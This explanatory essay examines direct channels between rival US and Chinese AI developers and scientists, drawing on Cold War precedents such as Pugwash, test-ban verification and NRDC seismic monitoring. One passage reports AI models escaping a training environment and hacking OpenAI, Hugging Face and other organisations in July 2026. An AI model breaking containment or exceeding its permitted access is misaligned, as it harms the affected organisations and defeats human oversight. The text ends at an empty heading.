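# Direct channels between AI labs and scientists across rival nations

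## What is a direct channel between rival AI developers, and why have one?

A direct channel is contact between companies or scientists of rival countries that does not pass through their governments. In artificial intelligence, the rivals are chiefly the United States and China, and the contacts range from meetings of senior professors to a safety researcher at one company writing to a counterpart at another. Physicists kept up similar contacts during the Cold War, most famously at the Pugwash conferences. People want such channels for AI because they worry that an accident at a laboratory will do damage abroad and look like an attack, and that one side will make a breakthrough. A breakthrough here means a sudden gain in AI capability, or in the speed of AI research, that changes who is ahead or how soon AI crosses a dangerous threshold.

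Suppose a laboratory in Beijing trains models close to the best in the world, and its staff hear from a former colleague in California that an American company has an unreleased system that does most of the company's research. The company has published nothing. The colleague may be right, may have misread an ordinary result, or may be repeating what the company tells investors. The managers in Beijing must decide whether to move staff and chips from safety testing to training, but only people at the rival company could tell them whether the colleague is right.

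A milder case of this occurred in April 2026, when the American company Anthropic released Mythos, a model with a new level of skill at cyberattacks. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reported that high-level concern about AI risk then rose in both countries. By May, American officials were exploring an emergency channel with Beijing, which *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) attributed to shared alarm over the model. Because Anthropic had announced Mythos, outsiders had much more information about it than they would have about a rumoured, unreleased system.

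### How a rumour speeds up a race

A rumour can matter even to people who doubt it. Let p be the probability that a laboratory assigns to the rumour, L the loss it could avert by speeding up if the rumour is true, and c the harm from speeding up, including accidents that the skipped tests would have prevented. The laboratory expects to gain by speeding up whenever pL > c, or p > c/L. If its managers think L is twenty times c, the threshold is 5%, so a story they consider very probably false can be enough to make them speed up.

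Leaders on both sides of the Pacific have reasons to think L is large. President Trump has said repeatedly that the nation that leads on AI "wins", according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the world. Anyone who holds such a view ought to react even to weak evidence, and that reaction then becomes evidence for the other side. When the Beijing laboratory buys chips and shortens its tests, the Californians see it hurrying and may conclude that it knows something they don't, so both can end up racing even though neither had a breakthrough.

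The same inequality limits what talking can do. A denial that lowers p from 30% to 10% changes nothing in the example, because 10% is still above the threshold. The listener would have to believe the denial almost completely, which is hard to achieve between rivals. If the rumour is true, an honest answer raises p close to 1 and gives the laggard more reason to hurry. A channel therefore calms a race mainly when there was no breakthrough, or when it carries something that lowers L, such as news that the advance is narrow or that the leader plans to use its lead for testing. The calculation leaves out a good deal (a laboratory without spare chips cannot speed up, whatever it believes), but it suggests that more information does not always slow a race.

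### What a channel might carry

The clearest reason for a direct channel is to warn rivals about accidents. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI models broke out of its training environment and hacked both OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open AI models. Anthropic later found that its own models had compromised three other organisations in the same month. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* discusses these incidents alongside cases involving models from Google and the Chinese company Moonshot. If the swarm had reached a Chinese bank, engineers there would have had good reason to suspect an American attack. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy has warned that mistrustful powers could mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for intentional escalation. A company that recognised its own agents could correct the mistake within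 hours, though it would be admitting to harm it might have to pay for.

The managers in Beijing wanted to know whether the system exists, what it can do and at what cost. These facts about capabilities are the ones a company guards most closely. Statements of intent are easier to give. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in September 2026 that his company had slowed its development before and would do so again. A rival that could rely on that would have less reason to rush, but it has no way to check, and OpenAI can change its plans.

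Safety methods, such as a test of whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon, require less trust, because the receiver can run the test and see whether it works. *China US launch AI dialogue*, published by the newsletter aisafetychina in June 2026, summarised the views of a Tsinghua scholar who considers a sweeping US-China framework unrealistic. She would begin with technical exchanges on safety evaluation, scenario exercises, a common terminology and a means of communicating about incidents, none of which concerns who is ahead.

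### Tracks, laboratories and scientists

Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. Track 1 is between officials, Track 1.5 mixes officials with private experts, and Track 2 involves only private experts. The first US-China talks on AI, held in Geneva in May 2024, were Track 1. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) lists officials from the White House and the Departments of State and Commerce on the US side, and a delegation from five Chinese state bodies and a Communist Party office on the other. The dialogue on AI in national security that the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua have led for seven years is Track 2. Edelman, a speaker in Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), said it has lasted because of mutual interest, since the two governments do not trust each other on these issues, and that the wider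 political relationship constantly makes it harder.

Direct channels only partly overlap with Track 2. People in a Track 2 meeting usually discuss policy and hope that officials will hear about it, while two engineers comparing notes on a test don't have that aim. Track 1.5 falls outside the definition as long as officials carry the message, although the private participants may well keep talking after the officials leave.

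It also matters whether the contact is between laboratories or between scientists. In lab-to-lab contact, staff or executives of one developer talk to those of another with their companies' consent. They can draw on unpublished results, and some can stop a training run, but they also compete for customers and answer to company lawyers. Contact between scientists is less formal. Researchers, mostly from universities, speak in their own names, as at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where senior Chinese and Western scientists have met since 2023. They can say openly what they would regard as dangerous, but few of them know what a company is running privately. A professor in Beijing could ask a colleague at Stanford whether a rumoured system is plausible, but would need to ask the company whether it exists.

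### Who can speak for whom

A professor commits nobody but herself. This is often an advantage, because she can suggest an idea and leave her government free to adopt or disown it. A company employee may have the exact information the rival wants but no right to share it. If he passes on a warning without permission, he risks his job, and the listener cannot tell whether the company stands behind it.

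A chief executive can commit a company but not a country, and the distinction is easily lost. On September 12, 2026, Amodei published an essay calling for slower AI development. He urged the United States to keep its restrictions on chip sales to China and added that pacing the technology globally would require China's cooperation. Amodei does not make American policy, but Beijing responded much as it would have to someone who did. ABC News reported that China's foreign ministry complained of "fearmongering" and that the state-run *Global Times* called the essay a Cold War playbook.

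State-backed institutes have the opposite problem. Their researchers have better access to officials, so a foreign visitor may not know whether they are offering an opinion or testing a ministry's position. American agencies have similar suspicions about Chinese companies. On September 8, three agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of malicious distillation campaigns. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one so that it acquires some of the stronger model's abilities cheaply. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) notes that the agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns; China called the charge groundless. An official who accepts the charge is unlikely to regard a call from Moonshot as private.

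### The official talks of 2026

The American and Chinese governments have themselves discussed AI only intermittently. After the Geneva talks, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima in late 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva channel then lapsed when the American administration changed, as Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* recounts. The Americans had sent technical experts to Geneva while the Chinese sent political and foreign-policy officials, which Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes as a mismatch. More than two years passed without another official AI dialogue, a gap that Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, called remarkable given the pace of the technology.

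At their summit in Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to resume government talks on AI. The first took place in New York on September 20, between Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng. Bessent told reporters afterwards that the United States had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security, but he did not explain how it would work. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Beijing had not said by the next day whether it would accept the proposal. The talks did not cover chip export controls.

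On September 23, Amodei and Altman, speaking for two of the companies, told the UN Security Council that AI had become a threat to global security and asked governments to write shared rules. According to Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, Amodei wanted to begin with modest agreements acceptable to every country, for example one that prohibits AI-assisted bioweapons. Governments would next develop ways to check that the others were keeping their promises, and finally set up a worldwide alert system. Altman asked governments for fast, shared reporting of incidents. Roytburg also points out that a few rich companies could most easily meet requirements for heavy testing and coordinated pacing, so the appeals were not free of self-interest.

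Trump posted the next morning that he wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is", and his summit with Xi in Washington seemed to do so. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) described the summit as ending without a formal AI agreement. But within hours, both governments announced that they had agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and hold another round of dialogue in November (ABC News, *China and the US agree*, 2026). In the passages that *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces, the American text uses "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred term, where the Chinese text uses "AI".

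An agreement to set up a channel leaves nearly all of its terms to be settled. According to Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a Chinese commentary that drew on conversations with Track 2 participants, the November round would have to decide what counts as a major risk, which incidents a government must report and how quickly, what information it must share, and what happens if it fails to. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on November 10 Bessent spoke of the channel as agreed and said he also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing models before release.

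Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump said they favoured "minimum guardrails" but had not gone into what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The firmest result Bessent reported was an understanding that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. His account, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), does not mention the incident channel. On November 24, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next dialogue as due that month. By early December there was no public sign that the channel was working.

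### Why an official line leaves room for private contact

Even over a working line, governments could share only what they know. Anthropic itself discovered what its models had done in July, and a Treasury official can pass on such a discovery only after the company has understood and reported it. Lim and Kok identify the private sector as a missing element of the American proposal. The line is also only for incidents, which excludes a rival's sudden gain in capability, although such a gain may do more to start a race than any accident. The exchange on testing that Bessent hopes for would include only some of what safety researchers could discuss directly with each other, probably in less detail.

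Official lines also have a poor record of being answered. In 1999, after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. The Geneva talks ended within one presidency, while the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue continued through the same change of administration. Private contact is still no substitute for official channels, because a company cannot promise that its country's armed forces will hold back, and officials would make the decisions in a real crisis. But private contact can get technical facts early to people who understand them, even when the governments are not speaking.

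Some officials might still prefer the government channel to be the only one. Chow reported that Jeannette Chu, a former American export control attaché in Beijing, defended official dialogue in July 2026 partly as a way to learn where China is going with AI, where it has succeeded and failed, and even how to exploit its vulnerabilities. If Washington can learn this by talking, Beijing can learn the same about American AI, and a researcher eager to help may reveal more than a trained diplomat would. Officials who believe that Chinese firms are already extracting abilities from American models have one more reason to worry about what employees give away.

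Direct channels could also weaken a government's bargaining position. Looser chip controls were among Xi's chief requests in September, and an American executive who offered a Chinese company restraint or technical help might give away something that negotiators hoped to trade. Executives can also appear to speak for the country. Amodei and Altman asked the Security Council for shared rules one day after Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. A Chinese listener that week could choose which American position to believe, and an administration that wants to present a single position has reason to want fewer speakers.

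## What did the Pugwash conferences achieve in the Cold War?

The Pugwash conferences are private, unofficial meetings at which scientists from rival countries discuss nuclear weapons and related dangers. They began in 1957 and still run, and supporters of scientific dialogue on AI cite them as a precedent. Gardels, in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, presents the International Dialogues on AI Safety as a similar exchange. He credits Pugwash with influence on the 1963 test ban, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty and the conventions on chemical and biological weapons. Enough evidence survives for the test ban and the ABM Treaty to trace a particular idea from the scientists towards their leaders.

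### Origins and method

In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test, Castle Bravo, produced a much larger explosion than its designers had expected. Fallout sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat outside the exclusion zone, and one man died. *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War* (Kraft, Nehring and Sachse, 2018) explains that the accident drew the world's attention to a weapon that governments had developed quickly and in secret. On 9 July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell read out the Russell-Einstein Manifesto in London. He, Albert Einstein and nine others had signed it, warning that the hydrogen bomb put the future of the human race in doubt and calling on scientists to meet and discuss what to do.

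The signatories included a Pole but nobody from the Soviet Union. Lüscher (2020), who worked with the records of the Soviet Pugwash committee, writes that Russell sent a draft to the physicist Dmitri Skobeltsyn. With the Communist Party leadership's approval, Skobeltsyn replied that he wanted to meet and edit the text first. Russell published it without him but kept trying to bring Soviet scientists to a conference, because he thought the conference could not succeed without them.

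The first Pugwash conference took place in July 1957, when 22 scientists from ten countries met on the steel magnate Cyrus Eaton's estate in the Canadian village of Pugwash. Eaton paid for this meeting and two later ones. The organisers then broke with him because the scientists needed to look neutral and many Americans saw his anti-war activities as pro-Soviet.

A small Continuing Committee decided whom to invite. Scientists came as individuals, not as representatives of their governments, and talked in private. Kraft and Sachse (2020) explain in *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs* that the organisers hoped participants would pass useful findings discreetly to political contacts at home. Participants could agree on a public statement, but it did not bind any government.

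The method depended on who those contacts were, and the organisers liked to invite Western scientists who were close to government. Jerome Wiesner attended the Moscow conference in late 1960 and became President Kennedy's science adviser within weeks. Henry Kissinger, who took part in 1962, was national security adviser when the United States negotiated the ABM Treaty. Aleksandr Topchiev, a chemist and vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, led the early Soviet delegations and sometimes reported on his travels directly to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev.

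### Sealed boxes for a test ban

By 1962 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had been arguing for years about how to police a ban on nuclear tests. Distant instruments can pick up an explosion in the atmosphere, but an underground test shakes the ground much like a small earthquake. The Americans and British therefore wanted to send inspectors to the sites of suspicious tremors. Soviet leaders objected that inspectors would spy.

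Better instruments reduce the number of inspections a ban needs. Suppose, for illustration, that seismographs leave 60 tremors a year unexplained and inspectors may visit the sites of three, chosen at random. A country that carries out one secret test then has a 5% risk that inspectors will visit the test site. If instruments inside the country could explain all but 12 of the tremors, the risk from three visits would rise to 25%, which might be enough to deter cheating.

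At the London conference in September 1962, three American and three Soviet scientists proposed a way to get such readings without foreign staff. The Federation of American Scientists' *Newsletter* (1962) reported the plan two months later. A large network of unmanned stations would record tremors in sealed "black boxes". The host country would periodically give the boxes to an international authority, which would check them and analyse the records. The scientists thought the authority would then need to request very few inspections. American negotiators had suggested unmanned stations before, but only to supplement international control posts and inspections.

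Soviet officials soon showed interest in the plan. American officials studied it too, although the press reported doubts that such a system could be made tamper-proof. On 19 December a British minister told Parliament that negotiators were trying to find out what Moscow meant by its offer of three black boxes on Soviet territory, to which international staff would have access (Hansard, 1962). The same day, Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy offering three stations and two or three inspections a year. This was a real concession, since in July Kennedy's National Security Council had been discussing what to do about a Soviet refusal of on-site inspections, according to a State Department list of documents.

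The concession was also much smaller than the scientists' plan, which called for a large network of stations, not three. The British government thought unmanned stations could help detect tremors and, in the right places, identify some of them. It still wanted some inspections because the stations could not identify every tremor. Kennedy replied to Khrushchev that the American side had spoken of eight to ten inspections a year. The Americans later came down to seven, the Soviets stayed at three, and the talks on a complete ban stalled.

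In August 1963 the three governments signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them to continue underground. Each government could watch for the banned tests from outside the others' territory, so it didn't need black boxes or inspectors. FAS had noted in November 1962 that the American and British proposals already included a partial ban without controls. The black boxes therefore contributed little to the treaty.

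The idea still went from a conference to a letter between heads of government in little more than three months. It is less certain that the conference caused Khrushchev's offer, because governments were also working on the problem. Time reported in the summer of 1962 that Pentagon researchers had found better ways to tell an explosion from an earthquake, and that Kennedy was considering control stations run by each country's own technicians. The participants soon disagreed in public. BRACERS, a catalogue of Russell's letters, lists a December 1962 letter from Joseph Rotblat, the secretary-general of Pugwash, to the *New York Times* answering Kissinger's comments on the scheme.

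### The case against missile defence

Anti-ballistic missiles are designed to shoot down incoming nuclear missiles, and both superpowers were developing them in the early 1960s. Some American scientists came to think they were dangerous, even though a weapon that only protects cities looks harmless. The simplest reply to a rival's defences is to build more missiles until enough can get through, so one side's defences speed up the arms race.

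Missile defences could also make a crisis more dangerous. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles, and a surprise attack would leave the victim with 200. Without defences, those 200 could still destroy the attacker's cities, so neither side would gain by striking first. If each side also had 300 interceptors that rarely missed, the attacker could stop all 200 of the victim's remaining missiles, but the victim could not stop a first strike by 1,000. In a crisis, each government would know that it was safer to strike first and that its rival knew this too.

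Soviet scientists did not accept the argument at first. Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues (2019), in *Article Review Forum No. 852*, write that the Soviet participants did not initially assume that each side's ability to retaliate keeps the peace, and that the Americans worked hard to persuade them. The Soviet armed forces still wanted to be able to strike first if an American attack seemed imminent, so a warning about the temptation to strike first would have sounded strange to people used to that strategy.

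The best evidence of a change of mind concerns Mikhail Millionshchikov, a vice-president of the Soviet Academy who headed the Soviet Pugwash group. Rani's *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile* re-examines material that Matthew Evangelista collected for his book *Unarmed Forces*. In January 1964 Millionshchikov seems to have been deeply sceptical of American arguments about missile defences. He was more sympathetic later that year, after more informal meetings with Americans, and two American scientists who knew him before and after credited those meetings. According to von Hippel's *Arms Control Physics*, the Americans also proposed a treaty limiting missile defences in their conversations that year. Millionshchikov and Lev Artsimovich, the head of Soviet fusion research, then helped persuade their government.

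### The smaller meetings

Much of this persuasion took place outside the main conferences, in talks between Americans and Soviets only. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian-born American physicist, suggested such talks at the second Pugwash conference in 1958, with ten to fifteen scientists discussing disarmament unofficially. Topchiev took the idea home and won the support of the minister in charge of nuclear research and of Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet atomic programme. In June the three proposed it to Khrushchev, and the party leadership approved it the same month. No meeting followed that year, but Lüscher notes that the idea returned in 1960 with much greater success.

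The Americans kept their own officials informed. In September 1960 Szilard (1960) sent his correspondence with Topchiev to William Foster, who would soon run the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, and promised to suggest that the organisers keep him up to date. By 1962 the plan had grown into a full-time study group. Brennan (1963), a strategist at the Hudson Institute in New York, was one of five members of an American Academy of Arts and Sciences committee who met five Soviet counterparts one evening in Cambridge, England. He writes in *Personal Notes on the "Pugwash" Conferences on Science & World Affairs* that the Soviets said they were ready and waiting, while the Americans were still looking for people to take part.

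The two sides eventually settled for periodic meetings of the Soviet-American Disarmament Study group, chaired by the Harvard biochemist Paul Doty. In Peace Magazine's *How They Ended an Arms Race*, the physicist Richard Garwin recalls trips to Moscow with the group, which met at the Soviet Academy and elsewhere. The US government did not always approve of such contacts. Evangelista and colleagues report that in the early 1960s the State Department forbade members of the arms control agency's advisory board to pursue bilateral talks with Soviet scientists under the Pugwash name.

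Three years after Millionshchikov apparently changed his mind, his government was still unpersuaded. In June 1967, at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, explained the danger of missile defences to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, who rejected the argument. At a Pugwash conference that year, a leading Soviet scientist argued for limits and a Soviet military official argued against them, and political leaders learned of the dispute. In December, Soviet officials attended a session of the study group.

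Formal arms talks opened in 1969. Nazarkin (2021) records that the two governments took a year and a half, until May 1971, to agree to aim for a permanent treaty on missile defence, along with some limits on offensive weapons. The ABM Treaty of 1972 allowed each country to defend its capital and one missile base. Two years later they reduced this to one site each.

### How much was the scientists' doing?

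There is good evidence for the early part of this account but poor evidence for the later part. American scientists almost certainly changed some Soviet minds. Without the meetings, Soviet scientists could have found the argument against missile defence only in American journals or in Soviet commentary on American debates, where it concerned American interests. Rani adds that some Soviet citizens turned against missile defence without attending Pugwash, by reading and thinking for themselves, though Evangelista considers them unusually independent.

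Much less is known about what the scientists told their leaders. They knew people close to Kosygin and to Leonid Brezhnev, who had replaced Khrushchev in 1964. Rani found very little direct evidence that they used these connections, though the secrecy of Soviet policymaking could explain the gap. The documents that do survive need careful reading. Evangelista found one in the Moscow archives particularly valuable, a September 1972 report in which Millionshchikov reviewed fifteen years of Pugwash to justify further government support. That purpose gave him good reason to exaggerate his influence.

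Soviet leaders had other reasons to sign. They wanted an arms control success, and they had heard the case against missile defence from American officials as well as from their own scientists. They may also have stopped believing that the technology would work. Rani thinks it about equally likely that Soviet technical advisers had all become pessimistic about missile defence or that some still had hopes for it. In the first case, Moscow was giving up almost nothing and would have accepted limits anyway. In the second, the scientists' warnings were crucial. On those odds, there is at most an even chance that the treaty depended on the scientists. Rani still counts Pugwash as a big win for Track 2 diplomacy, which seems a little generous.

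A detail of the treaty gives some support to the pessimistic version. The two sides agreed to discuss limits on new kinds of defence "based on other physical principles" if such defences appeared. According to the Russian International Affairs Council's *Disarmament in History and at Present*, the reason was a powerful laser that Soviet engineers were testing in Kazakhstan, in the hope that it would do what interceptor missiles could not. Soviet leaders would have wanted to protect that project if they simply doubted interceptors, but would have had little reason to if they had come to see every effective defence as a danger.

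The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did less to slow the arms race than its supporters had hoped. The Soviet nuclear stockpile kept growing fast after 1972, and the United States had no plans at the time for a defence against a full-scale Soviet attack. But the treaty was part of the first bilateral arms control agreement between the two countries, it made later talks easier, and it lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

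### Delegates under instruction

Western critics suspected that Soviet delegates said what the Communist Party told them to say, and the archives show that the party tried to arrange this. Lüscher found that party leaders approved the Soviet delegates to the first conference. One of them, Vladimir Pavlichenko, came as a translator and watched the meeting for the KGB. For the second conference, the delegates received twelve pages of directives, including instructions to press for an end to nuclear tests and to remind listeners of the Sputnik satellites. Before a 1959 conference, they had orders to dismiss American and British worries about how to monitor a test ban.

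The party also used Pugwash for publicity at home. In August 1957 the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, proposed taking advantage of the scientists' movement against nuclear tests. Within about a month the authorities had run a press campaign, collected signatures from 198 scientists for an immediate ban on nuclear weapons, and brought more than 2,000 scientists and scholars to a meeting in Moscow.

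Some American opponents went further. *The Pugwash Connection*, a column on the website of the conservative activist Phyllis Schlafly, accuses Wiesner and other participants of designing a policy of unilateral American disarmament. The missile defence talks count against that charge, because in them Americans persuaded Soviets to accept an American idea. Andrei Sakharov, the Soviet physicist and dissident, was a more serious critic, who wrote to the Pugwash conferences in 1975 and 1982. *Two Letters to the Pugwash*, a 2026 conference paper, interprets his letters as criticism of both Soviet science diplomacy and the limits of the dialogue.

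American delegates were not wholly independent either. Evangelista and colleagues note that some of them kept in close touch with the White House, partly because this made Soviet scientists take them more seriously. By the same reasoning, the main reply to the critics is that a delegate the party trusted could carry a message to it. At the 1958 conference in Austria, Topchiev read out a telegram of greeting from Khrushchev, and some Western scientists took it as proof that he merely repeated his government's position. His delegation answered that the telegram showed how much influence Soviet scientists had. The answer was self-serving, but a few months earlier Topchiev had taken Szilard's proposal to Khrushchev and returned with approval. Sakharov could speak more freely, but his 1982 letter never reached the meeting he wrote it for.

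Brennan saw how the messages travelled. At lunch in Cambridge, a Soviet general named Nikolai Talensky remarked that a division commander facing defeat might fire his nuclear weapons without permission. Brennan asked what he would think of fitting the weapons with combination locks that only a distant headquarters could open. Talensky dismissed the idea but pocketed the notes. When Artsimovich saw a sketch of the same idea in London, he thought for about half a minute, objected that the headquarters would become an attractive target, and then pocketed the sketch. Brennan was sure that Artsimovich would take the idea home, and concluded that the Soviets probably had no such locks.

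The party's control limited what delegates could do in return. Western and Soviet participants had planned a joint journal on arms control, and the Soviet editors clearly wanted it. The plan collapsed in London when they had to admit they could not circulate a Russian edition at home. Brennan guessed that Soviet officials did not want to print articles they could not veto. By the time missile defence became an important subject at Pugwash, the Soviet government had relaxed its control over the delegation, although it still followed the discussions closely.

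### What made the channel work

The Soviet scientists' most important advantage was their standing at home. Topchiev could write to Khrushchev, and Millionshchikov and Artsimovich were senior men in an academy that the leadership respected. Scientists with less standing might have had no effect, even if they had agreed with the Americans on everything.

They also needed leaders who were already looking for an agreement. Khrushchev took up the black boxes when test ban talks were stuck over inspection, and Brezhnev's government accepted limits on missile defence when it wanted an arms control success. A good technical idea was not enough when the two governments remained too far apart, as they did over the number of inspections.

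Persuasion took time and worked best in small groups. *Pugwash 1962* (Dyson, 1962) contrasts that summer's informal, single-subject meeting in Cambridge with the one in London. Brennan counted about 50 participants in Cambridge and 200 in London, many of them new to disarmament. Even in London, six people produced the black-box proposal. Brennan had to explain another of his ideas to Artsimovich twice before Artsimovich understood it, and the head of the Soviet delegation seems to have needed several meetings to reconsider missile defence. Americans who met him only once would probably have gone home thinking they had failed.

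Finally, the ideas that spread most easily were ones listeners could judge for themselves. Artsimovich could see the weakness in a combination lock without having to trust Brennan, and a Soviet physicist could work through the case against missile defence on paper. Listeners could not check claims about weapons in this way. When General Talensky told the Cambridge meeting that the Soviet Union now had plenty of mobile missiles, Brennan noted that Talensky might not know the facts, or might be saying what he wanted Washington to hear. Rani found no evidence that either government used Pugwash to tell the other about its plans for missile defence.

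## What happened when rival nuclear laboratories worked together?

At Pugwash, scientists could explain ideas to rivals but could not check the rivals' claims about their own weapons. From 1986, American specialists also did technical work with Soviet, Russian and Chinese colleagues. They recorded seismic waves near a test site, measured nuclear explosions and built systems to guard plutonium and uranium. Most of this work succeeded technically. Some of it lasted for decades, but some collapsed within a few years.

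### Seismometers in Kazakhstan

In August 1985 the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, stopped nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration declined. American governments had long objected that they could not be sure of catching secret tests, and Moscow had resisted inspections. Then in October the physicist Evgeny Velikhov surprised a conference in Copenhagen by saying that the Soviet Union would let foreigners set up seismometers around its main test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan (von Hippel, Cochran and colleagues, 2025, *An appreciation*). Velikhov was a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences and had known Gorbachev since their student days.

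Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), a private American environmental group, was already promoting the same idea. *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project* (Cochran, 1987) describes how fast the project moved. Cochran proposed the plan in Moscow on 22 May 1986, and within a week NRDC and the Soviet Academy had agreed to set up three stations around the main test site in each country. NRDC raised about $1 million in three weeks and got an export licence for the instruments in just over a week. The seismologists opened the first Kazakh station on 9 July and had opened all three by the end of August, about 200 kilometres from the test site.

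The project was private only on the American side. Velikhov had government approval for the basic idea before he signed, but von Hippel and colleagues report strong opposition in the Politburo. The CPSU Central Committee issued its formal decision, *CPSU CC Resolution* (1986), on the day the first station opened. It put Velikhov in charge and told the propaganda department to arrange an interview in *Pravda* and a television report from a station. An American seismologist on the project had told the Los Angeles Times, in *Seismology Experts*, of a strong suspicion that the Soviets had reasons other than science, but thought the experiments could be valuable anyway, and seems to have been right on both points.

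The stations recorded earthquakes, industrial blasts, American nuclear tests in Nevada and background ground noise, which limits how small an explosion a station can detect. They did not record Soviet nuclear tests. After the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, a military official flew to each station a few days before every explosion and sealed the instruments. The team then had trouble getting back to restart them, so at first the stations were off about half the time. Cochran did not think this ruined the project, because its main purpose was to show that such stations could catch secret tests. The shutdowns also gave NRDC advance notice of Soviet tests, which Moscow had never announced before.

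The recordings from Nevada helped with a dispute about Soviet cheating. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. American analysts estimated the yield q of a Soviet test from its seismic magnitude M, using the formula

M = A + B log q + b,

where A and B are constants from past tests and b corrects for the rock under the test site. Hot rock under Nevada weakens seismic waves. Kazakhstan has no such rock, so from a distance a Soviet explosion looks larger than an American one of the same yield.

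According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), American analysts in 1977 chose a correction only about half as large as the data suggested, to be sure of not underestimating Soviet tests. Because the scale is logarithmic, making half the correction leaves an error equal to the square root of the original one. In Alaska, which like Kazakhstan lacks Nevada's hot rock, an 80-kiloton American test looked like 300 kilotons by the Nevada formula, 3.75 times its actual size. If the error in Kazakhstan were the same, half the correction would still make a lawful 100-kiloton test look like 194 kilotons. From 1981 to 1990, American administrations repeatedly accused Moscow of "likely" violations.

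The new stations offered a way to measure b. A seismic wave weakens as much going from Nevada to Kazakhstan as it does going from Kazakhstan to Nevada, and the American government knew the yields of its own tests. Cochran reported that the early data were consistent with Soviet compliance. He and Paine both worked for NRDC, which wanted a test ban, but van der Vink and Paine also cite a series of reviews that found no technical basis for the charge of noncompliance.

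The project quickly influenced Congress. On 8 August 1986 Representative Edward Markey showed the House the first seismogram, and the House voted for a one-year halt to American tests above one kiloton if the Soviet Union continued its own moratorium. Von Hippel and colleagues credit the project with reviving support for a complete ban. But it can have been only one cause of the ban, because the United States kept testing until 1992, after the Soviet Union had dissolved.

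### The Joint Verification Experiment

The Reagan administration preferred to measure explosions with a method called CORRTEX. Engineers lower an electrical cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and the rate at which the cable shortens gives the yield. This works only if the host announces the test and lets foreigners work beside it, so CORRTEX can check the size of a declared test but cannot detect a secret one.

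The administration used the NRDC project to press for its own method, CORRTEX. When NRDC invited five Soviet seismologists to choose the Nevada sites in September 1986, American officials said they could visit the sites only if they first watched a nuclear test and a CORRTEX demonstration. Moscow refused. The seismologists got seven days in the country and stayed in California, where they chose the sites from slides, rock samples and geological maps.

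The accuracy of both methods was in doubt. American officials said that seismic estimates could be wrong by a factor of two. But stations inside the Soviet Union could pick up three kinds of wave with independent errors, and combining them would reduce the factor to 2^(1/√3), or about 1.5. Calibrating the site with explosions of known yield would improve the estimates further. The administration claimed a factor of 1.3 for CORRTEX, but an error of one metre in the distance from the bomb to the cable could change the estimate by 50 kilotons. In 1988 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded that CORRTEX would not be much better than well-calibrated seismic stations.

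The two governments agreed to test the methods together in the Joint Verification Experiment. Soviet and American teams measured one explosion in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and another at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* describes the experiment as the first chance for scientists from the two countries' weapons laboratories to work together.

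The Nevada result was embarrassing because CORRTEX measured the American explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the treaty limit, while Soviet seismic stations put it at 140, according to the Soviet news agency TASS. The State Department said the test had complied with the treaty. The experiment still helped the governments agree on how to check each other's tests, and the Senate approved the treaty in September 1990.

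How much the official experiment owed to the private one is unclear. NRDC had shown that Moscow would accept American instruments near its test site, which probably made a larger experiment easier to propose. But a White House statement in the Reagan Library (1988) credited an American initiative, and the administration was already promoting CORRTEX in the summer of 1986. The administration also had a different aim from NRDC. A Pentagon official who had just left the administration wrote in 1988 that some of his former colleagues liked CORRTEX because time spent on it would delay a complete test ban. To that extent, the official experiment competed with the seismologists' project.

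### Russian laboratories after 1992

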